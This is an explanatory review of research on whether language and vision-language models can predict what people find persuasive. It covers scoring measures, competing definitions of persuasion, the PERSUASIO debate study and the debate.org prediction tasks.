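# Can language models predict whether an argument or image is persuasive, and does reasoning before prediction help?

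## The prediction task and how it is scored

Persuasiveness prediction is the task of judging whether people will find a message convincing, without asking them. The message can be a reply in an online argument, a full debate, or an image that urges drivers to slow down. Computer scientists have worked on the problem for about a decade, at first with programs that looked for particular linguistic features. More recently they have used language models, which are AI systems that learn from a large body of writing how to continue a text and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. Vision-language models, which some papers call multimodal large language models (MLLMs), also take images as input.

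Researchers ask how often a model's verdict matches that of real readers and viewers, and whether the model does better when it writes out its reasons before it answers, as models often do in mathematics. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers pose the task and measure success, and a model that looks competent on one measure can look close to useless on another.

### What the model receives and what it returns

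In the simplest version of the task, the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about one message. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The model reads the original post and one reply, then answers "true" or "false" to whether the reply would change the poster's view. Posters award a "delta" to replies that changed their minds, so the correct answer is already recorded.

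Image tests work in much the same way, except that the model needs both the picture and the message it is meant to support, such as "Do not smoke", because the same picture can support one message and undercut another. The model answers "persuasive" or "unpersuasive" in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and "High" or "Low" in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025).

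Other tests require the model to choose between two messages. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses pairs of ChangeMyView replies to the same post, and the model must pick which of the two received a delta. Random guessing is right half the time. Pairing holds the topic fixed and removes the need for a threshold, because even a model that rates every reply as persuasive must choose one. The format is less realistic, however, since most replies on the forum change nobody's mind and readers there don't see matched pairs with one guaranteed winner.

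In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) show the model both sides of a debate. The model can answer "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", so random guessing scores 33.3%.

The model can also return a number. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset in which people rated images from 0 to 10 by how strongly each one motivated them to adopt a behaviour, and the model has to predict the rating. In some tests of text, the model predicts the average shift in opinion that a message would produce across a whole population, rather than one person's reaction.

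Any of these formats can include facts about the reader. The debate test includes details such as age, party and religion, and sometimes the person's stance on issues like abortion. Kim and colleagues provide questionnaire scores for personality and values. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, search the person's old Reddit posts and comments for anything that might be relevant to the argument. This history averages 784 records for each post under study. With such facts in the prompt, the model has to predict whether this particular reader would be persuaded, which is harder but arguably closer to how persuasion works.

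### Why researchers want such tests

Researchers can test whether a message persuades by showing it to people and seeing whether they change their minds, but doing this well takes many participants. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 people to compare 19 language models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used 3,832 in 2024 for a much simpler study, in which people rated a claim, read one argument for it and rated the claim again. The results also go out of date quickly, because each new model needs a new experiment. Some experiments would also be unethical. For example, Anthropic pointed out that studying AI disinformation "in the wild" could mean exposing real people to a disinformation campaign.

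A prediction test also needs human raters, but only once. Kim and colleagues paid 2,521 raters $2.90 each, or roughly $7,300 in total, and anyone can now test a new model against the same ratings without recruiting more people. Rescala and colleagues build on this saving by treating the ability to recognize convincing arguments as a cheap proxy for the ability to produce them. That proxy needs its own evidence, because a good judge of arguments may not be able to write them.

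A reliable predictor would also be useful in itself. Park and colleagues envision a system that drafts several campaign or health messages and picks the one most likely to work on a given person. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar. They trained a model to predict belief change, had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted change. The same tool could help defend against persuasion. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) lists content moderation and the detection of influence campaigns among its uses. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, its author suggests that an email program could warn readers about a message that is trying to persuade them. The author worries more about offensive use, in which an operator generates many texts, posts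 only the "fittest", and so has less need to evade bot detection.

Researchers also want to use models in place of human participants in simulations of elections or online discussions, which only makes sense if the models react to arguments roughly as people do. This assumption needs to be tested. When Anthropic tried to replace its human raters with models in 2024, the models' scores did not correlate well with the raters'.

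### Ways of getting an answer out of a model

Researchers give a model the task in a prompt, which is the text (and sometimes images) the model receives before it responds. Rescala and colleagues use prompts with four parts: a role ("You are an expert debate judge"), the debate, the question, and a constraint on the form of the answer. Under **direct prediction**, the constraint is that the model must give only the answer, with no reasons first.

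Scoring is harder when a model doesn't answer in the requested format. Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, never replied with just the requested word when judging who had argued better. A script extracted "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" from its sentences in 95% of cases. On another question, the script recovered an answer from only 81% of the replies of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, so that model's accuracy could not have exceeded 81%, however well it understood the debates.

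**Reasoning before answering**, also known as chain of thought, means instructing the model to write out its reasons before it gives its answer. The added instruction may be as short as "Let's think step by step", the wording that Park and Kim use, or it may prescribe what to consider and in what order. The written reasons are the model's **rationale**. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so a rationale can affect the answer that follows it. However, the rationale is not necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached that answer.

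A **reasoning model** produces a long chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes large gains from this kind of training in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can check each step. No one can prove in this way that a photograph of a wrecked car will make people slow down, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about success in predicting persuasion. Comparing direct prediction with prediction after reasoning also needs some care, because a reasoning model may reason at length before a "direct" prediction even when the prompt does not ask it to.

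Prompting leaves a model unchanged, whereas **fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on examples of one task, adjusting the internal connection strengths ("weights") that determine its output. For persuasion, each example may pair an image and message with only the correct label. It may also include a rationale, often written by a larger "teacher" model, so that the smaller model learns to give reasons with its verdict. A fine-tuned model has been trained on people's answers to similar items, and an ordinary prompted model may not have been, so a gap in their performance can reflect knowledge of the raters' habits as much as any deeper understanding of persuasion.

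### Keeping score

Suppose a test contains 100 images, of which people found 50 persuasive and 50 unpersuasive. A model says "persuasive" 90 times and is right 48 of those times. The full count looks like this:

| | Model says "persuasive" | Model says "unpersuasive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found it persuasive | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| People found it unpersuasive | 42 | 8 | 50 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right, here 56 of 100 (48 plus 8), or 56%. **Recall** is the share of persuasive images that the model finds, here 48 of 50, or 96%. **Precision** is the share of its "persuasive" verdicts that are right, here 48 of 90, or 53%. Recall alone would be misleading here, because the model labels 90 of the 100 images persuasive. This is called over-prediction, and it is common in vision-language models.

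**Balanced accuracy** reveals the model's tendency to call images persuasive. It averages the share of persuasive images judged correctly (96%) and the share of unpersuasive images judged correctly (8 of 50, or 16%), which gives 56%. Flipping a coin or giving every image the same answer would score 50%.

**Cohen's kappa** asks how far agreement goes beyond what chance would produce. People call half of the images persuasive and the model calls 90% of them persuasive. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "persuasive" on 45% of images (0.5 × 0.9) and both would say "unpersuasive" on 5% (0.5 × 0.1), so they would agree half of the time by luck. Actual agreement is 56%. Kappa divides the gain over luck by the largest gain possible:

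κ = (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.12

A kappa of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual convention anything up to 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement.

Many papers also report **F1**, a single number that combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum) and is low when either is low. The model above has an F1 of 69%, only two points higher than the 67% a program would get by answering "persuasive" every time.

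Half of the images in the example were persuasive. Many collections have a smaller share, which makes plain accuracy very misleading. If only 30 of 100 items are persuasive, a program that always answers "unpersuasive" is 70% accurate. The table compares that program with the model from the example, assuming the model still calls 96% of persuasive images and 84% of unpersuasive ones "persuasive".

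| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 50 of 100 persuasive | 56% | 53% | 96% | 56% | 69% | 0.12 |
| Always "persuasive", 50 of 100 persuasive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0 |
| Example model, 30 of 100 persuasive | 40% | 33% | 96% | 56% | 49% | 0.08 |
| Always "unpersuasive", 30 of 100 persuasive | 70% | none | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

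In the bottom two rows, the model with a little real ability gets 40% accuracy and the program with none gets 70%. Balanced accuracy ranks them correctly, and it is the only measure of the model's overall performance in the table that doesn't change with the mix of items. Real datasets are often unbalanced too. Park and Kim's test set has 384 "Low" images and 178 "High" ones, so always answering "Low" would get 68% accuracy. Park and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy on their ChangeMyView data because successful replies are so rare.

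Predictions on a scale need other measures. A correlation shows whether the model ranks items roughly as people do, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The root-mean-square error is how far the predicted scores typically fall from the actual ones, with large misses given more weight. A model that rates every image exactly three points too high has a perfect correlation but an error of three points.

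None of these measures shows whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it. ChangeMyView threads and old debates were on the public web long before developers trained most of the models in these tests. Rescala and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with 100 excerpts from their debates and could not get it to reproduce any of them in full, though they concede that this does not rule out memorization. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* strips identifying details from the replies, then compares the model's judgments when the prompt names the forum and when it does not.

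People disagree about what persuades them, which limits how high any model can score. The LessWrong post compared pairs of Anthropic's participants who had started from the same opinion and read the same argument, and found that one person's change in opinion was only weakly correlated with the other's. A model can therefore score far below 100% and still do about as well as another person would.

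## What counts as persuasive

Researchers have used "persuasive" to mean at least four things: how convincing onlookers find a message, who onlookers think argued better, whether a person reports having changed their mind, and how far a message shifts average opinion in a randomized experiment. A message can score high on one measure and low on another, so a model that predicts one may not predict the others.

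### Four quantities and where their labels come from

**Perceived persuasiveness** is how persuasive people say a message is. Onlookers rate the message or vote on it, as in the 0-to-10 image ratings described above. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, asked people which of two arguments was more convincing, then had GPT-4o rewrite the arguments with more or less emotion and asked again. The answer stayed the same in over half of cases.

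Such labels reflect the raters' tastes, prior opinions and lapses of attention, and they depend on who the raters were, which is often unknown. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets of judged arguments and found no information about the raters' backgrounds for 45 of them. Creators of 22 datasets used students or whoever was available, and only five tried to balance their raters on some characteristic such as gender or politics.

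**A judgement of who argued better** comes from a debate audience (as in the votes on debate.org), experts or a set of formal rules. It differs from perceived persuasiveness because a judge can award a debate to a speaker who left them unmoved. The taxonomy that Romberg and colleagues use separates logical cogency (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience) and reasonableness (whether it helps to settle the dispute). Judges weigh these differently, and some favour their own side. Formal rules remove taste from the verdict, but whoever or whatever applies them can still make mistakes.

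**A report of having changed one's mind** comes from the person concerned, as with the "delta" on ChangeMyView. This seems closer to persuasion than an onlooker's opinion, but people are bad at reporting their own attitude change and often report their current opinion instead. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway.

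Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomized experiments. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the self-reports and the experiment showed effects in opposite directions. A different pair of questions, which asked people for their opinion and then for what it would have been without the information, gave the wrong direction in only 3 of 20. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects some details of the paper but doesn't change either count. This problem probably affects deltas less, since posters write down their opinion beforehand and nobody prompts them for a verdict. But a poster whose opinion shifts only a little, or who stops reading, may never award a delta.

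A **treatment effect** is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly shown a message and people not shown it. This label comes from comparing two groups, so it avoids the problems with self-reports but adds sampling noise. Many real effects are about one percentage point. To measure one advertisement's effect to within a percentage point either way, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each group, assuming the outcome is a yes-or-no vote that splits roughly evenly and they don't use people's earlier opinions.

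### Cases that pull the measures apart

When an argument delights people who already agree with it, they give it top ratings and might well name its author the winner of a debate. If a pollster asks whether it made them more supportive, many will say yes, for the reason Graham and Coppock give. But the treatment effect on them is close to zero, because they had little room to become more supportive. A dataset built from their ratings would label this argument highly persuasive.

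Conversely, a crude campaign advertisement can slightly shift average vote choice, even though viewers may find it clumsy and hardly any would say that it changed their mind. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 contests below the presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 contests and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured in a survey immediately after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in the field. Their simulations still suggest that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could decide a close election. They also tested many theories about which features make an advertisement work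 and found at best limited support for any of them, so an advertisement's polish is a poor guide to its effect on voters.

An anti-smoking image might move one viewer two points towards quitting and another two points away. The average treatment effect would be zero, the viewers' votes would be split, and a label based on one viewer would depend on which one the researchers happened to ask. The image still persuaded someone, but an experiment can't easily identify that person, because nobody can both see the image and not see it. The average is what a campaign needs if it must show everyone the same poster, whereas a predictor that tailors its verdict to the individual must account for the difference between viewers.

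### Do ratings predict real effects?

Health campaigns often test draft messages by asking a panel how persuasive they are, which is much cheaper than running a trial. Communication researchers have argued for years about whether this works. The case in favour rests largely on correlations. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* used statistical modelling to test which comes first, and its results favoured the view that perceived effectiveness leads to actual effectiveness. But its first two datasets measured everything at a single point in time, which makes it hard to establish the order.

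The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objects that these correlations compare people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages. In the made-up example below, three smokers see advertisement A and three others see B. Each smoker rates the advertisement, then their intention to quit, from 0 to 10.

| | Ratings | Intentions to quit | Average rating | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
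| Advertisement A | 3, 6, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Advertisement B | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 | 5 | 6 |

Across the six smokers, the correlation between rating and intention is 0.92, so people who rated their advertisement higher also tended to intend more strongly to quit. But a campaign that chose the better-rated advertisement would pick A, even though the smokers who saw B had stronger intentions on average. The correlation across people does not show which advertisement has the higher average.

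O'Keefe also suggests that the correlation might come from smokers' existing intentions. Smokers who already plan to quit tend to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while committed smokers tend to find them stupid. The first group would then quit more often even if the advertisements had no effect.

In practice, ratings do not reliably identify the more effective message. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that the better-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of cases, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between how messages ranked in ratings and how they ranked in actual effectiveness was −0.05, close to zero. If those figures hold for the kind of messages given to language models, a model that predicted human ratings perfectly would still pick the more effective message only slightly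 more often than chance.

The best reply to the critics is a randomized trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, which assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements were rated higher than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who watched them were less susceptible to vaping at the last visit. In the statistical analysis, ratings of an advertisement's likely effect on behaviour accounted for all of the benefit, while ratings of how well it held attention and provoked thought accounted for only a small part. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites the trial as evidence against the critics.

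That seems too strong. The trial shows that ratings can distinguish a real anti-vaping advertisement from a control video, and that the wording of the rating question matters. O'Keefe's figures are about choosing between two competent advertisements, which is harder. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* illustrates the difference with messages from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In pretests, people rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. In the experiments that followed, all four messages tested raised people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message.

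Some recent AI studies measure both perceived persuasiveness and attitude change. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that sometimes adapted to their physiological signals without telling them. When the adaptation was hidden, it raised the chatbot's perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale. Attitudes also moved further towards the chatbot's position, by an estimated 0.57 points, though the lower end of the confidence interval was only just above zero (0.06). Measuring only perceived persuasiveness would have made the effect look stronger.

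Asking people to forecast a message's effect on others does not clearly solve the problem. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, found that campaign professionals predicted no better than laypeople across 172 messages. *Politicizing mask-wearing* is a little more encouraging. Its 1,034 forecasters made predictions about seven messages, and those predictions correlated with the results. Academics and practitioners predicted better than laypeople, but all groups overestimated the effects.

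Measured attitudes are a better stand-in for behaviour than ratings of how much people like a message are for attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of different kinds of message was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

### PERSUASIO: the same debaters under two measures

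*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared onlookers' votes with the outcome of debates under formal rules. Its platform, PERSUASIO, follows a system Henry Prakken published in 2006. Each sentence counts as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding or retracting. The platform tracks what each speaker has committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. A debate with no loser after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a human took part, is a draw.

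The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI systems. Robinson and colleagues built the systems from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, using each model in three ways: alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team with access to a database of political arguments. All 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. AI systems debated each other in 144 of them, humans debated AI systems in 36, and humans debated each other in 12.

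For the onlookers' ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of excerpts from different debates, each four turns long, and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gives 9,702 judgements. Robinson and colleagues then turned both the votes and the debate results into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ, chosen to fit the observed wins and losses, so that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

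P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

All nine AI systems finished above all 13 humans in the onlookers' ranking. The formal ranking looks quite different, as these examples show.

| Debater | Rank by onlookers' votes | Rank by formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
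| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

The two rankings disagree on the order of 38% of debater pairs, while unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent, confident text wins votes without being better argued. The design of the agent teams fits this explanation, since one agent selected sentences for qualities such as tone, clarity and emotional impact.

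The paper's description of humans as showing "the opposite pattern" goes further than its data. In the published formal ranking, a human came first and humans hold five of the top ten places (the text says six), but the AI systems still have a better average rank, 8 against about 14 for the students. Their lead is smaller than in the onlookers' ranking, where the averages are 5 and 16.

The formal ranking is also the less reliable of the two. It rests on 192 debates, many pairs of debaters never met, and Robinson and colleagues report no significance tests. Mistral Medium, which came second, was the only model that never debated a human. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a model that never conceded could avoid defeat however poor its arguments were. The software that sorted sentences into the six moves was unreliable too, with an F1 of only about 0.6 on a test of 60 sentences.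 Neither ranking shows whether anyone's opinion changed, because nobody measured the onlookers' views before and after reading. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a reasoning model. The study does establish fairly firmly that British readers preferred the models' side of short excerpts to the students'.

### Predicting persuasion and being persuaded

A model that concedes a debate has, in a sense, been persuaded, but this is different from predicting what will persuade people, although titles and abstracts often make the two sound alike. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied which images sway vision-language models. An image-editing model changed features such as lighting and background in photographs of products, houses and hotels, and in computer-generated pictures of job candidates, while keeping the subject the same. Gemini 3 Flash judged successive versions,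 and the editing continued until new versions stopped winning. Nine models then chose between images in simulated tasks such as shopping or hiring, and the edits significantly raised the chance that they would pick a given option.

That experiment measures the model's own choice, so there is no wrong answer. In a prediction test like Park and Kim's, people's responses determine the right answer, and the model has to match it. A model might always choose the sunlit hotel room itself and still predict correctly that most guests would prefer the other photograph. A model whose own choices no edit can change might also be excellent at predicting which edits work on people.

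If the same things persuade models and people, a model's own susceptibility can help predict what will persuade people. Cherep and colleagues found that their edited images also shifted the choices of 154 human participants. Chen and Eger tested their arguments on 11 language models as well as on people. Overall, the models reacted to emotion in broadly the same way as people did, but they were poor at matching individual judgements. A model's own reactions may therefore be a rough guide to how an average audience will react, but they are a much worse guide to how one reader will react to one argument. When a researcher prompts a model with "which do you find more convincing?", it is unclear whether the researcher is testing its ability to predict the average reaction or the individual one.

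### How disagreement limits the score

Suppose 70% of viewers find an image persuasive. A predictor given this figure but no information about individual viewers does best by answering "persuasive" every time, which is right for 70% of them. In general, if a share *p* of people find an item persuasive, the highest possible accuracy for such a predictor on that item is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If 90%, 70% and 50% of viewers find the three images in a test persuasive, the highest possible accuracy on the test is the average of those figures, 70%.

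Researchers can raise the ceiling by asking several raters and using the majority verdict as the label. With five raters, the majority will call the image that 70% of people find persuasive "persuasive" about 84% of the time, so the ideal predictor now scores 84% on it. Adding raters raises this further, unless an image splits people evenly, in which case the label is random no matter how many raters there are. Park and Kim kept only image-message pairs on which raters consistently agreed. Rater disagreement therefore explains little of their models' error, but their test leaves out images that attract some viewers and repel others.

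Estimating the ceiling takes more raters than most datasets have. If three people rate the 70% image, they will all agree 37% of the time by chance, and the image will then look like one that everybody sees the same way. On average, estimates from three raters would put its ceiling at 79%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels, and it affects persuasion labels too. The calculation also requires individual raters' answers, which Romberg and colleagues found for only 24 of their 103 datasets.

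Some disagreement among raters is predictable, so the maximum achievable accuracy can rise when a model has information about each rater. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by things like inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. If the 70–30 split arose because every non-smoker found the image persuasive and no smoker did, a model given each viewer's smoking status could predict every response correctly. Personal information would not help if the split came from raters clicking at random.

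Average judgements of persuasiveness are easier to predict than individual ones. In the PERSUASIO study, raters' agreement on which excerpt was more persuasive was only 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like Cohen's kappa). But each debater's place in the ranking drew on 882 judgements, and the separate rankings from women, men, left-leaning raters and centrist raters were all almost identical to the overall one. Each group's votes also count towards the overall ranking, which makes the larger groups' rankings look more similar to it. A model could reproduce the overall ranking perfectly and still often be wrong about which of two excerpts a particular reader would find more persuasive.

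## Picking the stronger argument, in general and for a particular reader

In 2024 Rescala and colleagues tested whether language models could predict an audience's overall verdict and one reader's response, using the same collection of online debates for both. They concluded that the models did about as well as people. Their results mostly support this, but people did badly on two of the three tasks, and one of those two has little to do with persuasion.

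### Three questions about the same debates

The debates come from debate.org, a now defunct website where two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds and other users voted. Durmus and Cardie first collected them for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018). From more than 78,000 debates, Rescala and colleagues kept 833 about politics that had at least two complete rounds, at least three votes and two speakers who wrote roughly similar amounts. They discarded another 199 as trolling, misfiled or impossible to summarize. Titles like "A Debate On The Electoral College" don't show what "Pro" stands for, so they wrote a clear proposition for each debate by hand. The 833 debates had 4,871 votes from users who had filled in enough of their profiles.

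Voters on the site had said which debater made the more convincing arguments, which side they agreed with before the debate, and which side they agreed with afterwards. Each answer could be "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", and each question became a task for the models:

- **Who argued better.** The model reads the debate and predicts the verdict of the majority of voters.
- **Stance before the debate.** The model sees the proposition and a list of one voter's traits, but not the debate, and predicts which side that voter started on.
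- **Stance after the debate.** The model sees the debate and the traits, and predicts which side the voter ended on.

For the two stance tasks, Rescala and colleagues used 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. They paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the same questions about the same voters, which gives a human score to compare with the models' scores. All four models date from 2023.

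| | Who argued better | Stance before | Stance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24.91% | 41.56% | 41.24% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.69% | 41.39% | 42.28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.74% | 41.73% | 38.97% |
| GPT-4 | 60.50% | 42.82% | 44.38% |
| All four models combined | 61.94% | 45.91% | 46.86% |
| People | 60.69% (individual voters) | 39.32% (crowdworkers) | 39.86% (crowdworkers) |
| Classifier trained on voters' traits | not tested | 55.34% | not tested |
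| Random guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

On the first task, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by almost 18 points, and Llama 2 scored below the one-third expected from guessing. Too few answers were missing to explain Llama 2's score. It may have kept giving an answer that voters rarely gave, but the paper has no breakdown that would confirm this.

On the stance tasks, every model and the crowdworkers scored between 39% and 44%. GPT-4 was better at judging debates, but it had little advantage in guessing what a particular person believed.

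Mistral's score of 42.28% is doubtful because it lies outside its own reported 95% confidence interval of 32.06% to 38.28%. The likely cause is that almost 19% of Mistral's replies on this question had no usable answer. The score may exclude those replies while the interval counts them as wrong. Counting them as wrong in the score too would lower it to about 34%, which is inside the interval. If this explanation is right, Mistral barely beat guessing. One of Llama 2's results in a separate test of prompts has the same mismatch.

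### What a reader's traits are worth

Rescala and colleagues combined the four models by "stacking" them, which meant using their answers as inputs to a logistic regression. They fitted this simple statistical model to voters' real answers to determine how much weight to give each model. They split the data into 20 equal parts, trained the regression on 19, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

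Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and who err independently, are right 65% of the time by majority vote. If they always err together, the vote is no better than any one of them. The four models disagreed a lot about voters' starting stances, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.2 for most pairs, so combining them could improve accuracy.

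The combined model beat the crowdworkers by a statistically significant margin on both stance tasks. Its lead over GPT-4 alone is much less certain, because GPT-4's scores fall within the combined model's confidence intervals. Unlike any single model, the regression that combines them could also learn how often voters on these three topics answered "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", and favour the common answers. Some of the gain may come from this rather than from pooling the models' judgement.

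A classifier that uses no language model did better still. Rescala and colleagues trained XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict voters' starting stances from their traits. The paper reports its accuracy as 58.25% in the text and 55.34% in the results table, and doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower figure is more than nine percentage points above the combined models' accuracy.

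The obvious explanation is that the classifier was trained on how hundreds of debate.org users with known traits voted on abortion, while a prompted model had to rely on general ideas about what, say, a progressive Christian woman with a graduate degree would think. The classifier may also sometimes have been given the voter's own stated position on the question it was predicting, which would have made its task easier. Its inputs included users' positions on 48 "big issues", including abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, and Rescala and colleagues do not mention removing the matching answer.

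The language models did not benefit from the same information. When Rescala and colleagues added the 48 positions to the prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 42.70% to 42.46%, and the other three models' scores also fell slightly. Asking the models for reasons first made no consistent difference. The low scores show that these models made poor use of a reader's traits, which may still be useful for prediction.

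Somewhat newer models can do a little more with such facts. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) asked nine small open models whether a particular debate.org user would agree with a statement. They showed the models the user's older stated beliefs and asked them to predict the newer ones. They removed any older belief too similar to the one being tested, the precaution that seems to be missing from the XGBoost comparison. The models wrote out reasons before answering.

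When given no information about the user, the models scored near chance on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree".

| What the model knew about the user | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Earlier beliefs | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.5% |

Demographics helped most with politics and religion, where people's views tend to follow their group. They added little for sports and entertainment, where earlier beliefs did help. In some categories, the models predicted worse with both kinds of information than with only one. A majority vote among the nine models generally beat the average model. Because the vote involved no training on users' answers, it is cleaner evidence than the stacking result that combining models helps.

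All of these predictions are about what people believe before anyone has tried to persuade them. A campaign could use these predictions to choose whom to address, but they don't show which argument would work on those people.

### How much "human-level" means

On the stance tasks, the human benchmark comes from crowdworkers who guessed a stranger's stance from a short list of traits. They got about 39% right, compared with 33% for random guessing, so a model that matches them does only slightly better than chance.

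Random guessing is also a weak baseline when one answer is more common than the others. *GRASP* (2026) tests a method that ranks arguments by which ones attack which, using 6,967 debates from the same site, on all topics and without ties. Always answering "Con" would have scored 59% there. The method scored about 49%, so the structure of attack and defence did not help predict what voters found convincing. If "Tie" were a possible answer, always answering "Con" would score lower, but probably still well above the third expected from random guessing. Rescala and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's 60.50% reflects an ability to judge arguments.

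The human score on the first task has a different problem, which may make the models look worse than they are. The paper describes this score in one place as the share of voters who agreed with the majority verdict, and in another as the agreement of each vote with the remaining votes in the debate. Under the first description, a voter's own vote counts towards the verdict, which raises the score, especially in small groups. Three voters who each pick one of the three answers at random will still agree with the verdict 63% of the time on average, if the verdict is the most common answer and a three-way split counts as a "Tie". With six voters, roughly the average in this dataset, the figure is about 53%. A model's score gets no such boost because the model has no vote. If the 60.69% includes the voter's own vote, it is inflated, and GPT-4 may have predicted the verdict better than a person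 who hadn't voted would.

A deeper flaw in the third task is that a person's stance after a debate depends mostly on their stance before it. This makes the task a poor test of whether a model can recognise arguments that would appeal to a particular person, which is how Rescala and colleagues present it. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters leave a debate with the view they came with. A program that knows everyone's starting view and predicts no change will score 90% without using the debate at all. A judge of persuasion who correctly identifies the ten voters who changed their view, and their new stances, will score only about 49% if they guess the other 90 stances from the voters' traits as accurately as GPT-4 did.

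Research on persuasion gives good reason to expect something like this. Durmus and Cardie found that readers' prior beliefs mattered more to persuasion on debate.org than the debaters' use of language. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), people who started out neutral changed their beliefs more after reading an argument than those who had already taken a side. The results of the third task also fit. GPT-4 scored only 1.6 points higher when shown the whole debate than on the task without it, and the crowdworkers scored half a point higher, while GPT-3.5 scored almost three points lower. The crowdworkers were instructed to repeat their first answer if they thought the debate had no effect.

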